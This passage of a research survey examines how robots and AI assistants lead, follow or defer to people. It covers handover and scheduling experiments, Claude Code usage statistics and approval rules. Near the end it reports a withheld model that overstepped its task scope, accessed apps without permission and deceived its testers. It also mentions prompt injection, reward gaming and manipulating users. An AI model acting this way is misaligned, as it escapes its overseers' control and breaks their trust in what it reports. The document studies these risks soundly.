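The command worked significantly better than silence or the "I think" line, and people trusted HERB about as much when it gave the command as when it was silent. There was no significant difference between silence and "I think", or between the two claims to know best. The researchers couldn't show that trust held up with "I think". One participant commented, "he thinks that he knows better than me".

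Neither claim gives a reason, and HERB never mentioned its sensor or the door, so the experiment provides little evidence about real explanations. Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that people had no way to check the claim and may have found it unhelpful or even offensive. They contrast this with an earlier study in which a car told drivers about an obstacle ahead, which they could see for themselves, and the message improved their driving.

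The success of the command is also a reason for caution, because if everyone obeys, people will follow a robot with the wrong plan as often as one with the right plan. The researchers cite an experiment in which people followed a robot labelled as an emergency guide during a simulated fire alarm, even though some of them had watched it navigate badly a few minutes earlier.

A robot can also show people what it can't do. Nikolaidis and colleagues describe another model in which the person's idea of the best plan changes as they watch the robot succeed or fail, and the robot may fail on purpose to teach them. For example, it might try to lift a full bottle that is too far away, so that the person learns early to leave the nearer bottles for the robot. This takes extra time at the start, like any attempt to lead, but it gives the person their own reason to change plans. It should work for someone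 who has overlooked a fact, as the tomato cook may have overlooked the long walk, but not for someone who just prefers their own way.

### Who assigns the work

In these experiments, the person already had a plan when the robot proposed another. Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues studied an earlier stage, when nobody has yet decided who will do what. In their paper *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (2014), a participant, a mobile robot called a PR2, and an experimenter acting as an assistant worked as a team to assemble a Lego model from eight kits of parts.

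Someone had to fetch and inspect each kit before anyone could build it. The people could do both jobs, but the robot could only fetch. Only two of the three could fetch at a time, and the team had to finish each kit within ten minutes of starting to fetch it. These limits make it hard to work out a good schedule by hand. The robot used a program that finds a nearly optimal one within seconds.

Each of 24 participants worked under three arrangements, in varying order. The robot always decided the order of the tasks, but the arrangements differed in who assigned them. Each total in the last column is the sum of the two average times.

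| Who assigned the tasks | Scheduling | Assembly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot assigned everything | 30 s | 520 s | 550 s |
| The participant chose their own tasks and the robot assigned the rest | 108 s | 564 s | 672 s |
| The participant assigned everything | 315 s | 582 s | 897 s |

The team was almost six minutes faster when the robot assigned everything than when the participant did, with nearly five of those minutes saved in scheduling and about one in assembly. Participants worked out their assignments on paper and did each kind of assignment only once, so they might have become much quicker with practice.

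Participants were most willing to work with the robot again when it assigned all the tasks, and least willing when they had to assign all the tasks themselves. The researchers had expected people to like shared control best and full robot control least. One participant said that comparing times for three workers was a headache. Others disagreed, and one wrote, "There is something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers." Some suggested that the robot should assign the tasks but let people override it, which the experiment didn't test.

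When participants shared control by choosing only their own tasks, they tended to pick work that didn't depend on their teammates. They did this less when they assigned tasks to the whole team. Sharing control in this way to keep a person involved may therefore lead them to work more separately.

In 2015, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues published a longer version of the paper, under the same title, which compares the robot with a human co-leader. The human fetched at the robot's pace and pretended to write the schedule, which the same program produced. When people chose only their own tasks, those working with the robot took on about 12% more work than the program would have given them, while those working with the human took on about 11% less. The researchers suggest that people underestimate how long their own work will take and overestimate how long others need, and make these errors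 more when the other worker is a robot.

People felt that the human co-leader understood and appreciated them more than the robot did. But giving the co-leader more authority improved people's opinion of the robot more than their opinion of the human.

McDonald and Gonzalez found that Overcooked players enjoyed a partner more when they could choose its settings, which seems to contradict the Lego result. Effort may explain the difference. Choosing a few settings takes moments, while assigning 16 tasks by hand took about five minutes and produced a worse schedule. People may like control when it is easy to use and doesn't slow the team down.

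Participants in the Lego experiment arrived without a schedule, and the robot saved them from having to make one. The result therefore also doesn't show that people like being led if it means giving up a plan they already have.

### What people lose by handing over the schedule

The Lego study measured speed and satisfaction, but not whether people still knew what their team was doing. Gombolay, Bair and colleagues (2017) later studied this awareness, along with workload and people's task preferences, in *Computational design of mixed-initiative human–robot teaming that considers human factors*. In a doctoral thesis, Gombolay (2017) reports that people's awareness of the situation got worse as the robot became more autonomous.

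This weakens the case for handing the schedule over to the robot. Someone who has stopped keeping track of the team is less able to notice a mistake in the plan or take over if the robot breaks down. In the Lego study the robot's schedule was nearly optimal, so people had little need to step in, and losing track would rarely have caused problems.

The thesis also describes how designers have to balance workload against people's preferences for how they work. For example, a robot could give only building tasks to a worker who likes building and dislikes fetching, but if there were few of those tasks, the worker would stand idle while others fetched. One participant in the Lego study wanted to choose tasks because some were more fun, even if the job took slightly longer. Scheduling tasks only to minimise time would rule out that choice.

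### Finding out who leads in a group

When a robot joins a group of people, some of them may already be following others. In *Influencing Leading and Following in Human-Robot Teams* (2019), Kwon, Li and colleagues describe such a team with a graph, with arrows linking each follower to the person or goal they are following. A trained model estimates how strongly each member is following each of the others, and the program builds the graph from those estimates. The robot can then use the graph to plan how to influence the team.

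Suppose three people are carrying boxes to the wrong exit, and two of them are following the third. A robot that estimated a separate α for each person might spend time trying to redirect all three. With the graph, it could concentrate on the leader. If it persuaded only a follower, it might split the group. The graph could also mislead the robot, because two people who walk the same way may have the same goal without either following the other.

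### When the researchers decide which plan is best

In the table and bottle experiments, the researchers decided in advance that the robot's plan was better. The second bottle became the better one only because the person had chosen the first. The results therefore measure how often people will switch, but not how often they would be right to switch. If the robot had been wrong about the bottles, it would still have succeeded by its own score.

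The bounded-memory model has the same gap. It needs a list of the possible plans and a value for each, and it learns from the person only how willing they are to switch. Suppose someone refuses to turn the table HERB's way because they have noticed a loose leg on that side. HERB will lower its estimate of α and eventually yield, which is the right result, but it will have learned that the person is stubborn rather than that its plan is bad. If the person had been more compliant, HERB would have carried on with its plan. To do better, the robot would have to treat a refusal as possible evidence about the task as well as about the person.

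Participants also had little reason to care which plan was used. The researchers had nudged them towards the worse way of turning the table, and no one's work or comfort depended on which bottle the arm picked up first. The participants in the Lego experiment were mostly students and young professionals whose jobs the robot didn't threaten, and each worked with it for a single 90-minute session. Gombolay and colleagues caution that factory workers, who might work beside a robot for years, could value control more.

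The percentages may also be out of date, because participants met these robots in 2017 or earlier, before most people had used a capable AI system. Someone who now relies on AI every day might be quicker to believe a robot that claims to know the best way, or quicker to doubt it after seeing AI make confident mistakes. The table-carrying results also come from videos, and people might respond differently to HERB if they were holding the other end of the table. In his thesis, Gombolay found that experts' trust in a scheduling program was more appropriate when a physical robot delivered its advice than when a computer did.

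## Robot experiments on handovers and shared loads

In the table-carrying and bottle tasks, the person and the robot had different plans. Partners who agree on the plan still have to settle its timing. When one person hands another a plate, they settle within a few seconds, and usually without speaking, who reaches first, where their hands meet, and when the giver lets go. The giver can set the pace by holding out the plate before the receiver is free, or let the receiver set it by waiting for an open hand.

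### The steps of a handover

In *Toward Seamless Human–Robot Handovers*, Strabala, Lee and colleagues describe a handover as two processes: the partners move close enough to transfer the object and exchange information that guides the transfer. The steps in the table come from *Adaptive Coordination Strategies for Human-Robot Handovers* (Huang, Cakmak and Mutlu, 2015).

| What the giver does | What the partners have to settle | What they can go by |
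|---|---|---|
| Picks up the object and brings it close | Whether to fetch it before the receiver is free | The receiver's progress with the last object |
| Holds it out | Who starts, how fast, and where their hands meet | Arm movements and gaze |
| Lets go | Whether the receiver has a firm hold | Grip force and pull |
| Draws the hand back | When to begin the next handover | Whether the receiver is busy |

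When one person hands an object to another, their hands usually meet about halfway between their bodies. A robot that always reaches for the same point makes the person come to it, but one that waits to see where the person's hand is going starts late. In *Object Transfer Point Estimation for Fluent Human-Robot Handovers*, Nemlekar, Dutia and Li combine the two approaches. Their nursing robot starts with an estimate from earlier handovers and corrects it as the person moves. Up to 45% of the way through the movement, the combined estimate predicts the meeting point better than either approach alone. The robot reaches and grasps in about 3.1 seconds, close to a human receiver's time.

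A robot can also use gaze to work out what to hand over. *Multimodal Human-Intent Modeling for Contextual Robot-to-Human Handovers of Arbitrary Objects* (2025) describes a robot arm that uses the person's gaze and speech to identify the object. The arm doesn't move until it has both, so the person initiates every handover.

Letting go is harder to get right, because a robot that releases too early drops the object and one that releases too late has to be tugged. *Temporal Tactile Encoding and Compliance for Intent-Aware Robot-to-Human Bimanual Handover* (2026) tests learned release policies with ten people, who each did ten trials per policy. In some trials the person pulled weakly, and in others the robot bent forward to follow a person who was stepping back. The bending trials check whether a policy releases the package when the robot is only following the person. The robot gives way when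 someone pulls on it, so a policy could learn to let go whenever the robot bends, even if the person isn't trying to take the package.

### Setting the pace, waiting or adapting

Before programming a robot, Huang and colleagues watched eight pairs of people unload a dish rack. One person handed over plates and cups, and the other put them on a shelf. In one of the two rounds, the receiver also had to match patterns on the dishes to places on the shelf. When receivers were busy, givers slowed down and then stopped if they needed to. Over 96 handovers with a busy receiver, givers waited 79 times. In 35 of those waits, the giver already had the next dish and was holding it close to their body. In another 24, the giver had not yet reached for it, and in 17 they had reached but not picked it up. Givers often showed initiative by fetching the next dish early, but they held it out while waiting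 only three times.

The researchers then programmed a robot arm to hand over dishes in three ways:

- The proactive robot fetched the next dish and held it out, whether or not the person was ready.
- The reactive robot didn't fetch the next dish until the person had put the last one away.
- The adaptive robot imitated the human givers by slowing down and waiting when the person was busy.

The adaptive robot tracked the person's joints with a camera to tell whether they were busy. For each reading, it found the 35 most similar readings from the human pairs and chose the most common step among them as the step the person had reached. In tests on the human data, it was right about 85% of the time, or 92% if it ignored guesses it was unsure of. If the person took longer than 1.36 seconds to put a dish away, the average for people without a second task, the robot slowed down and then stopped at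 its waiting position. It chose this position at random, in proportion to how often human givers had waited there.

Each of 24 participants worked with all three versions, receiving four plates and two cups in each round. In the easier rounds, they only had to put the dishes on a shelf, while in the harder ones they had to solve an arithmetic problem for each dish to find out where to put it.

The proactive, adaptive and reactive versions of the robot did equally well in the easier rounds, where people could put a dish away faster than the robot could fetch another. In the harder rounds, teams performed best with the proactive robot, less well with the adaptive one and worst with the reactive one. Yet people rated the proactive robot lowest for fluency, intelligence, awareness and patience, and rated the other two about equally. One participant felt they had to take the next plate while they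 were still holding one and working on a problem, "so that was stressful". Another found the reactive robot "almost too slow".

The adaptive robot was therefore a good compromise, but there may be a better one. The proactive robot waited with the dish held out, which human givers almost never did. A robot that always fetched the next dish early but kept it close until the person was free might be nearly as fast without putting pressure on them. Huang and colleagues didn't test this. They also didn't measure whether people solved the problems correctly, so people may have made more mistakes with the faster, proactive robot.

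### Handovers in 2025 and 2026

The dish-rack robot moved along the same preset paths in every round, so the experiment tested only its timing. Recent projects vary other parts of the handover. *A Virtual Mechanical Interaction Layer Enables Resilient Human-to-Robot Object Handovers* (2025) compares an "authoritative" robot, which can complete the handover by itself, with a slower one that needs the person to bring the object closer. In *Reactive Task-Oriented Robot-Human Handovers via Generative Hypothesis Selection* (2026), the robot follows the person, turning a hammer or mug to suit the grip they are about to use. *Movement Information from a Robotic Effector Influences Human Performance During Object Handovers* (2025) uses virtual reality to vary who starts moving and how the robot's speed changes, because this would be hard to do consistently and safely with a physical robot.

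Other robots learn when to act instead of following a rule such as the 1.36-second limit. The robot in *Toward Human-Robot Teaming* (2025) takes objects from people. At each step, its policy chooses a small movement and estimates the probability that the robot should grasp now, so the timing can change with what the robot sees.

A learned policy can still follow one plan for too long. *Learning to Assist* (2026) uses vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. The models plan several movements at a time, and the designer chooses how many the robot carries out before it plans again. In early trials, a robot that carried out 12 at a time made false commitments around handovers. A robot that carried out four at a time avoided them because it replanned before getting far into the wrong stage of the task.

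The researchers chose versions for their user study that avoided this problem, and neither made a false commitment in the study. The version with the longer plans was more efficient, but minor collisions during handovers suggested that it was less sensitive to people's actions. As with the dish rack, the robot gained speed by responding less to its partner's timing.

### Sharing the effort of moving a table

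When a person and a robot move a heavy object together, each can sense the other's push throughout. *The role of roles* (Mörtl, Lawitzky and colleagues, 2012) examines how they should divide the work. The person and the robot hold opposite ends of a table, and both know the route. To turn the table or move it sideways, each must apply a particular force at their own end. But along the line between them, only the total force matters, so they can divide it in any proportion.

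Let F be the total force needed along that line, and let r describe the robot's role. The division is then

robot's force = F(1 + r)/2, person's force = F(1 − r)/2

If r is 1, the robot supplies all of this force, and if r is −1, the person does. If r is 0, they supply half each. For example, when the table needs 40 newtons and r is 0.5, the robot supplies 30 and the person 10. If r went above 1 or below −1, the robot and the person would push against each other and waste effort.

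The robot estimates the person's force by calculating the total force needed to produce the table's movement and subtracting its own. This works with only one person, because the robot couldn't tell apart the forces of two people holding the table.

Mörtl and colleagues compared three rules for setting r. The constant rule keeps it at 0. The gradual rule starts at −1 and raises r while the person pushes in the expected direction or doesn't push at all. It lowers r when the person pushes the other way. The rate depends on the size h of the person's force, in newtons:

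- if the person agrees or does nothing, r rises by 0.02 × h per second, with h counted as at least 10
- if the person pushes the other way, r falls by 0.04 × h per second

If the person does nothing, the robot therefore goes from its smallest share to its largest in ten seconds. If they then push back with 20 newtons, it returns to its smallest share in two and a half seconds. The stepwise rule works similarly but switches between only three roles, −1, 0 and 1.

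Both changing rules treat it as agreement when the person stops pushing. That was reasonable in this experiment, because obstacles left only one sensible route and marks on the floor showed where to go. In a less familiar place, a person may stop pushing because they are unsure of the way, and the robot would then push harder.

Eighteen people moved a 44-kilogram table on rolling feet through a cluttered laboratory, using one hand and without talking. They took it to four parking positions and back, three times under each rule. All the differences in the results table are statistically significant.

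| | Constant role | Gradual changes | Stepwise changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | Slower | Fastest | Slower |
| Person's average force | Middle | Lowest | Highest |
| Pushing against each other | More | More | Least |
| Person's comfort | Higher | Higher | Lowest |

People felt more in control of the table with the stepwise rule than with the gradual one, even though they worked harder and were less comfortable. Under the gradual rule, the robot spent most of its time close to its largest share of the effort, and people mostly didn't notice its role changing. Mörtl and colleagues suggest that the stepwise rule could be better for training, because a learner seldom needs to take the initiative when the robot takes over smoothly, and so may not learn how the table handles.

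Mörtl and colleagues conclude that people preferred the constant role even though the gradual rule performed better. But all the significant differences they report in people's ratings involve the stepwise rule, so the evidence that people preferred the constant role to gradual changes is weak. The ratings fit better with a dislike of abrupt changes. Mörtl and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people preferred one partner to be more dominant, so people don't necessarily want equal effort.

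*Continuous adaptation makes for more natural interactions between robots and humans* (2015) also reported that a robot performed better in a range of tasks when it continuously adjusted its share of control than when its role was fixed. Vianello, Ivaldi and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of role transitions and adaptation in human–cobot collaboration*, still saw a lack of research on how people respond to such changes.

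### Patterns of waiting and taking the initiative

In the table experiment, the robot's role was a number researchers could read at any moment, but people's roles are harder to observe. *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors* (van Zoelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2021) used a leash between a person and a robot to make these roles visible. The pair crossed a field together. They started with 60 points, lost one each second, and gained 10 for each hidden object they collected. Only the robot knew where the objects were, and only the person could judge the route to the goal. An operator steered the robot by fixed rules. The robot followed the person when the leash was tight and generally headed for the objects when the leash was loose.

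A second study, *Becoming Team Members* (van Zoelen, van den Bosch and Neerincx, 2021), used a computer simulation in which a person and a virtual robot free an earthquake victim from a pile of rocks. The robot can lift and break large rocks, while the person can move only small ones but has a better idea of which rocks will fall. The robot tries three ways of working in the first three rounds, then uses reinforcement learning to choose between them.

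The researchers watched recordings of both tasks and described the patterns they saw. The table lists some that involve waiting or taking the initiative.

| Task | Pattern | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Leash | Proactive following | The person predicts where the robot is going and moves to suit |
| Leash | Leaving time to catch up | The person gets on with their own task but gives the robot time to follow |
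| Leash | Urging | The robot is passive, so the person prompts it to do more |
| Leash | Leading in short intervals | The person leads briefly, watches how the robot responds, and repeats |
| Rocks | Waiting for the partner to start | One partner does nothing until the other acts |
| Rocks | Signalling through the task | One partner tries out actions that they want the other to perform |
| Rocks | Damage control | The person acts to prevent harm the robot would cause |

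Leading in short intervals lets a robot test whether the human will follow. In one round, a participant tried to keep searching for objects near the goal and gave the robot several short pulls on the leash. The robot had already collected all the objects, so it headed for the goal whenever the leash went loose. The participant gave in and followed it.

The 18 participants in the leash study tended to reconsider who should lead when the robot found an object, pulled on the leash, left the route or stood still, or when they got close to the goal. Mistakes could also change the roles. When the robot drove over one participant's feet, the participant immediately took over its job of looking for objects.

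Judging by how they used the leash, six people led most of the time, and another six led at first but followed more as they went on. The second group scored higher on average, though the groups are too small to show that following raised the scores. People who led more also rated the collaboration as slightly less fluent. Leading may have lowered their ratings, or they may have led because the robot seemed uncooperative. The robot always gave way to a tight leash, so the study can't show what people do when a robot resists.

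In the rock task, the person's behaviour seemed to affect what the robot learned. Van Zoelen and colleagues grouped 21 participants by their behaviour. Eight didn't adapt to the robot, six learned to alternate between acting and waiting for it, and seven led it by waiting on top of the rocks they wanted it to pick up or break. With this last group, the robot learned earlier to use the two ways of working that people were steering it towards. The researchers didn't test whether the difference was statistically significant.

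In her dissertation, *Human-Machine Co-Learning*, van Zoelen argues that people and machines keep to stable strategies and then change suddenly, rather than adapting to each other gradually. The leash study only partly supports this. Of its 34 kinds of interaction, 17 were sudden adaptations, but five were gradual. The researchers also paid special attention to moments when someone switched between leading and following, which would make sudden changes easier to find. If van Zoelen is right, an agent that relies on a long average of its partner's past behaviour will often respond too late.

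*Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2024) reviews 77 papers on people and machines that adapt to each other. Researchers often use "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" interchangeably, which makes their results harder to compare. Many of the papers report benefits, including better performance (32 papers) and greater trust (18 papers). But 15 papers had fewer than ten participants and 23 didn't give a number. The average was about 20, so the main experiments on dishes, tables, leashes and rocks, with 18 to 24 participants each, are typical. Studies of this size can detect a strong dislike of a robot that holds out a plate too soon, but they could easily miss a mild preference between constant and gradually changing roles.

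## Evidence from AI assistants in use

Huang and colleagues gave the same people a robot that waited and one that didn't, but only 24 people took part. Companies have records of millions of sessions in which people use AI assistants to write code, browse the web and send email for their own work. But nobody told the assistant to lead in some sessions and follow in others, so researchers can't tell from these records how a session would have gone if the assistant had taken the other role.

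Unlike the cooks in Overcooked, these assistants can also talk. Suppose someone asks a coding agent to fix a slow web page. The agent follows if it speeds up that page and changes nothing else. It leads if it decides the database is the real problem and either starts rebuilding it or tries to persuade the person to have it rebuilt. It can also lay out both options and let the person choose, which shows initiative without pushing either one.

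### How often agents ask and people interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on the use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code normally asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file, but users can approve everything in advance. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks something or the user stops it.

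Anthropic attributes both trends to a change in how people supervise. Newcomers check each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but other causes could produce the same figures. Experienced users may set harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. Their turns may also be longer, and if they last twice as long, 9% per turn is a slightly lower rate per minute than the newcomers' 5%. And people who dislike handing over work may stop using Claude Code long before their 750th session, which would raise the average among those who stay even if no individual changed.

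On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. The table lists the most common reasons why Claude Code stopped and why people interrupted it. These reasons come from samples of 500,000 finished turns and 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself sorted.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the person interrupted | Share |
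|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
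| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change what they were asking for | 5% |

About three-fifths of the agent's stops (35%, 13% and 11%) left a decision to the person. In another third, the agent needed something before it could continue, so those stops are weak evidence about deference. The interruptions are harder to interpret because the largest group combines missing facts, such as "the page is slow only on phones", with corrections that reject the agent's plan, such as "leave the database alone".

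Anthropic concludes that models could already handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It didn't jump when new models came out, which suggests that people were giving existing models more autonomy. Among Anthropic's own staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

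The models have improved a lot since then, so the gap may be wider now. But even a more capable agent will sometimes have reason to stop. The most common reason was to offer the person a choice, and if two ways of fixing the page differ in cost or appearance, the agent still has to find out which one the person prefers.

Anthropic also looked at about a million individual actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. Claude classified 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks as having some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex tasks. People interrupt Claude Code more on hard tasks, which is compatible with this result because hard tasks take more actions. If someone checks four of the five actions in a small edit and 60 of the 100 in a large one, they step in 15 times as often on the large edit, although the share they check falls from 80% to 60%. Claude sometimes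 misclassified actions that had no human involvement, so the true figures are probably lower.

Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An AI partner can therefore often act first and accept corrections afterward, though one bad email can do more damage than many bad edits to a draft.

Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, but usage logs alone can't show whether it does. Suppose Claude asks whether to speed up a database query or store a copy of the page, and the person chooses the copy. The question was useful if Claude would otherwise have spent an hour on the query, but it wasted the person's time if Claude would have chosen the copy anyway. The log would look the same in both cases. Logs also don't show whether a person who didn't interrupt was content with the plan or wasn't watching.

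How often people accept an AI's work is also hard to interpret. Anthropic cites a 2025 finding by Sarkar (not the Sarkar who developed CoMeDi) that experienced developers are more likely to accept code written by agents. These developers may be better at describing what they want, or they may have stopped reading the code closely.

### Offers of help that nobody requested

Unlike Claude Code, which acts after someone gives it a task, the assistant studied in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts interactions unprompted. Fifteen professional programmers used the assistant, ProAIDE, for five days on their ordinary work in Fleet, a code editor from JetBrains.

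ProAIDE offered to improve the code after a person gave the AI a vague request, declined an edit by the AI, or committed their changes (recorded a finished piece of work in the project's history). Each offer was a small notice that the person could open, dismiss or ignore. People opened 52% of the 155 offers that followed a commit, 46% of the 35 that followed a vague request, and 31% of the 39 that followed a declined edit. They dismissed 62% of the offers that followed a declined edit, and one participant said these felt "like advertisement".

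Kuo and colleagues conclude that an assistant should hold its suggestions until a natural break in the work, such as a commit, a failed build or a test run, when people have attention to spare. They cite earlier studies in which suggestions at regular intervals interrupted people and reduced their focus.

The evidence for this rule is weaker than it looks from the headline figures. A vague request also comes in the middle of a task, yet people opened almost as large a share of the offers made then (46%, compared with 52%), and with only 35 such offers the difference could easily be chance. The declined edit differs from the other two moments because the person has just said no. An assistant that makes another offer after a refusal isn't following the person's lead, and people may have disliked that more than the interruption.

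However, people don't always refuse a suggestion because they disapprove of it. Before the field study, Kuo and colleagues watched seven developers use a prototype and found that the developers often turned down suggestions because they were moving to another task. An assistant that treated every refusal as a rejection of its plan would misinterpret these refusals.

The prototype also opened its chat window automatically, which the developers found intrusive. The final version's offer was easier to ignore, because the chat opened only if the person clicked on the notice, and the code changed only if they then applied the suggestion.

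People took 45 seconds on average to accept or copy a suggestion when ProAIDE started the conversation, compared with 101 seconds when they started it themselves. Kuo and colleagues take this as a sign that well-timed offers are easier to understand. But example snippets, which probably took more effort to adapt, made up 42% of the suggestions in conversations people started and only 15% in those ProAIDE started. The timings also leave out suggestions that people read and rejected.

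People opened ProAIDE's offers at stable rates over the five days, which suggests that the offers didn't become tiresome. But the number of machines in active use fell from 18 to eight over the same period. If the people who found ProAIDE annoying stopped using it, the rates could have stayed stable even as the original group grew tired of it overall.

### What programmers wanted, and when

In the final survey, two-thirds of the participants felt that ProAIDE helped them finish tasks faster, but only 27% considered its suggestions reliable and 47% felt comfortable accepting them. Some of its advice was sound, such as a warning that loading a file could cause an error, which one programmer had missed while following a code library's instructions. Other advice was mistaken because the assistant didn't know the project, as when it objected to repetition that the program needed.

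People disagreed about how proactive the assistant should be, and some wanted different things at different moments. One participant preferred to call it with a keyboard shortcut but wanted it to review every commit automatically. Another found dismissing its offers annoying but, after an edit had failed, wanted it to move the problem to the chat without asking. A single level of proactivity would therefore not suit either of them.

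These answers show what 15 people liked, which may differ from what helped them. The logs were anonymous, so the researchers couldn't check whether the people who praised the suggestions were the ones who used them. To protect privacy, the researchers also collected no code, so they couldn't measure whether participants' code improved.

Suggestions are best received when someone commits their code, but that is late for an assistant to lead. In Stone and colleagues' table, leading is worth most when many rounds remain. By the time of a commit, the person has already chosen an approach and carried it out. The assistant can still point out an unhandled error, but following a suggestion to build the feature another way would mean redoing the work. When the assistant makes an offer after a vague request, before the code exists, the plan is still easy to change.

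Kuo and colleagues suggest that a future assistant could learn when to interrupt, with people's responses to its offers as the reward. This would teach it to make offers that people open. It could then earn the reward with intriguing notices that waste people's time, just as some of Sheng and Paleja's cooks earned a handoff bonus by passing the same items back and forth.

### Scoring the whole conversation

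*CollabLLM* (2025) describes a reward that depends on how a conversation turns out. For each reply by the model, a program simulates ways in which the conversation could continue and averages the scores of the resulting conversations:

MR(mⱼ) = average over continuations f of R\*(t₁:ⱼ + f | g)

Here mⱼ is the model's reply at turn j, t₁:ⱼ is the conversation up to and including that reply, and g is the user's overall goal. R\* scores the whole conversation in light of that goal. Training then favours replies that tend to lead to better conversations.

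Suppose a user asks for a summary of a long report without saying who will read it. The assistant thinks the summary is for the company's board with probability 0.6 and for engineers otherwise. If it writes for the board straight away and is right, the conversation scores 10. If it is wrong, the user has to explain and wait for a second draft, and the conversation scores 6. Asking first takes a little of the user's time and always scores 9. These numbers are illustrative. Writing straight away scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4 on average, which is less than 9, so the assistant should ask.

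A judge who saw only the next message would probably prefer a draft summary to a question, because the question contains no summary. A model trained on such judgments therefore gets little reward for asking questions.

The method works well only if its simulated conversations are realistic. If the simulated user answers every question patiently and precisely, the model will learn to ask more questions than a busy person will tolerate. A simulated user with a fixed goal is also easier to help than someone who finds out what they want by looking at a first draft.

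The choice of R\* also affects the model's incentive to manipulate the user. If R\* measured only how pleased the user was at the end, the model could raise its score by talking them into wanting whatever it had produced, as the system in Carroll, Foote and colleagues' example gained by converting Bob. Scoring the conversation against the user's original goal removes much of that incentive, but it also doesn't reward the model for helping the user see that their goal was wrong.

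### Rules about asking and approval

Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous and encourages other developers to do the same with their models. The model still has to judge which tasks are ambiguous. A person who asks for a faster web page may think the request is clear even though the model can see five ways to carry it out.

Other rules require approval whether or not the model is uncertain. In its guidance for agents, Microsoft's *Responsible AI* tells designers to let users approve or reject an agent's actions before they happen. But Anthropic advises policymakers against requiring people to approve every action, because such a requirement creates friction and may not make anyone safer.

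Which side of the disagreement is right depends on whether people read what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users who see too many requests stop paying close attention to them. As in the off-switch game, asking helps only if the person's answer depends on whether the action is good, so it doesn't help when someone clicks "approve" every time.

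Anthropic's auto mode is meant as a safer way to skip requests for approval. Simon Willison, who blogs about software, agrees that it is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still lets through some actions it should stop. He worries most about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads, which can lead the agent to follow the attacker instead of the user.

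Anthropic prefers that people watch the agent and step in when necessary. This only works if they notice when something goes wrong, and Gombolay found that people became less aware of the situation as a robot became more autonomous. Mistakes are easier to notice in software, because a programmer can run the code and see whether it works. A patient or client may have no similar way to check medical or legal work.

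Some products ask for approval only when more is at stake. Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails, schedules meetings and manages files for its user, shows each action in the conversation and needs explicit approval for sensitive ones, according to Microsoft's *Application card*. Microsoft's Scout agent can also work in the background, where it has tighter permissions than in a live conversation, which makes sense because a user who isn't watching can't interrupt it.

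Agents with this kind of initiative are already in use. In Anthropic's study, some customers' agents sent meeting reminders automatically and others monitored email for urgent messages. On scales from 1 to 10, Claude rated both groups at about 7.5 for autonomy but only 1.7 for risk. Agents that displayed patients' medical records were rated 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. How independently an agent works is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it could do, and a rule that required approval only for the most independent agents would miss the ones that display medical records.

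In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Its overriding objective is that humans keep meaningful control over AI, and it forbids models to try to evade human oversight. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that the company was not yet using the draft in training and planned to revise it after a public consultation, with the revised code guiding its models from 2027. The ban on evading oversight is a minimum, because an agent could obey it and still ask needless questions or choose a poor plan that nobody checks.

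### When an agent goes beyond the task

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. Kobie (2026) writes in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that the model didn't stay within the scope of its tasks. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model also tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers during internal testing.

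Gangwar adds that OpenAI had expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help. An agent that works alone for longer makes more choices that its instructions don't cover, so it has more chances to misjudge what the person would allow. The episode shows that a developer will hold back a more capable model partly because it oversteps. Tests inside a company can't show how often the model would have overstepped in ordinary use.

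Opening an app without permission also differs from most of the ways an AI partner led in the earlier experiments. People could push back when HERB led, but they can't when an agent acts without permission and then hides it. Such an agent could even look better in the usage logs, because people don't interrupt actions they don't know about.

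## How deference and initiative can be measured

Researchers can rarely tell from usage logs whether an assistant was right to ask, act or hold back. In a cooperative game, they can record every move, but most still judge an agent mainly by the team's score. That score can hide how little the agent contributed. In Counter Circuit, for example, either cook can make soup alone, so a person can make up for an idle partner by working harder.

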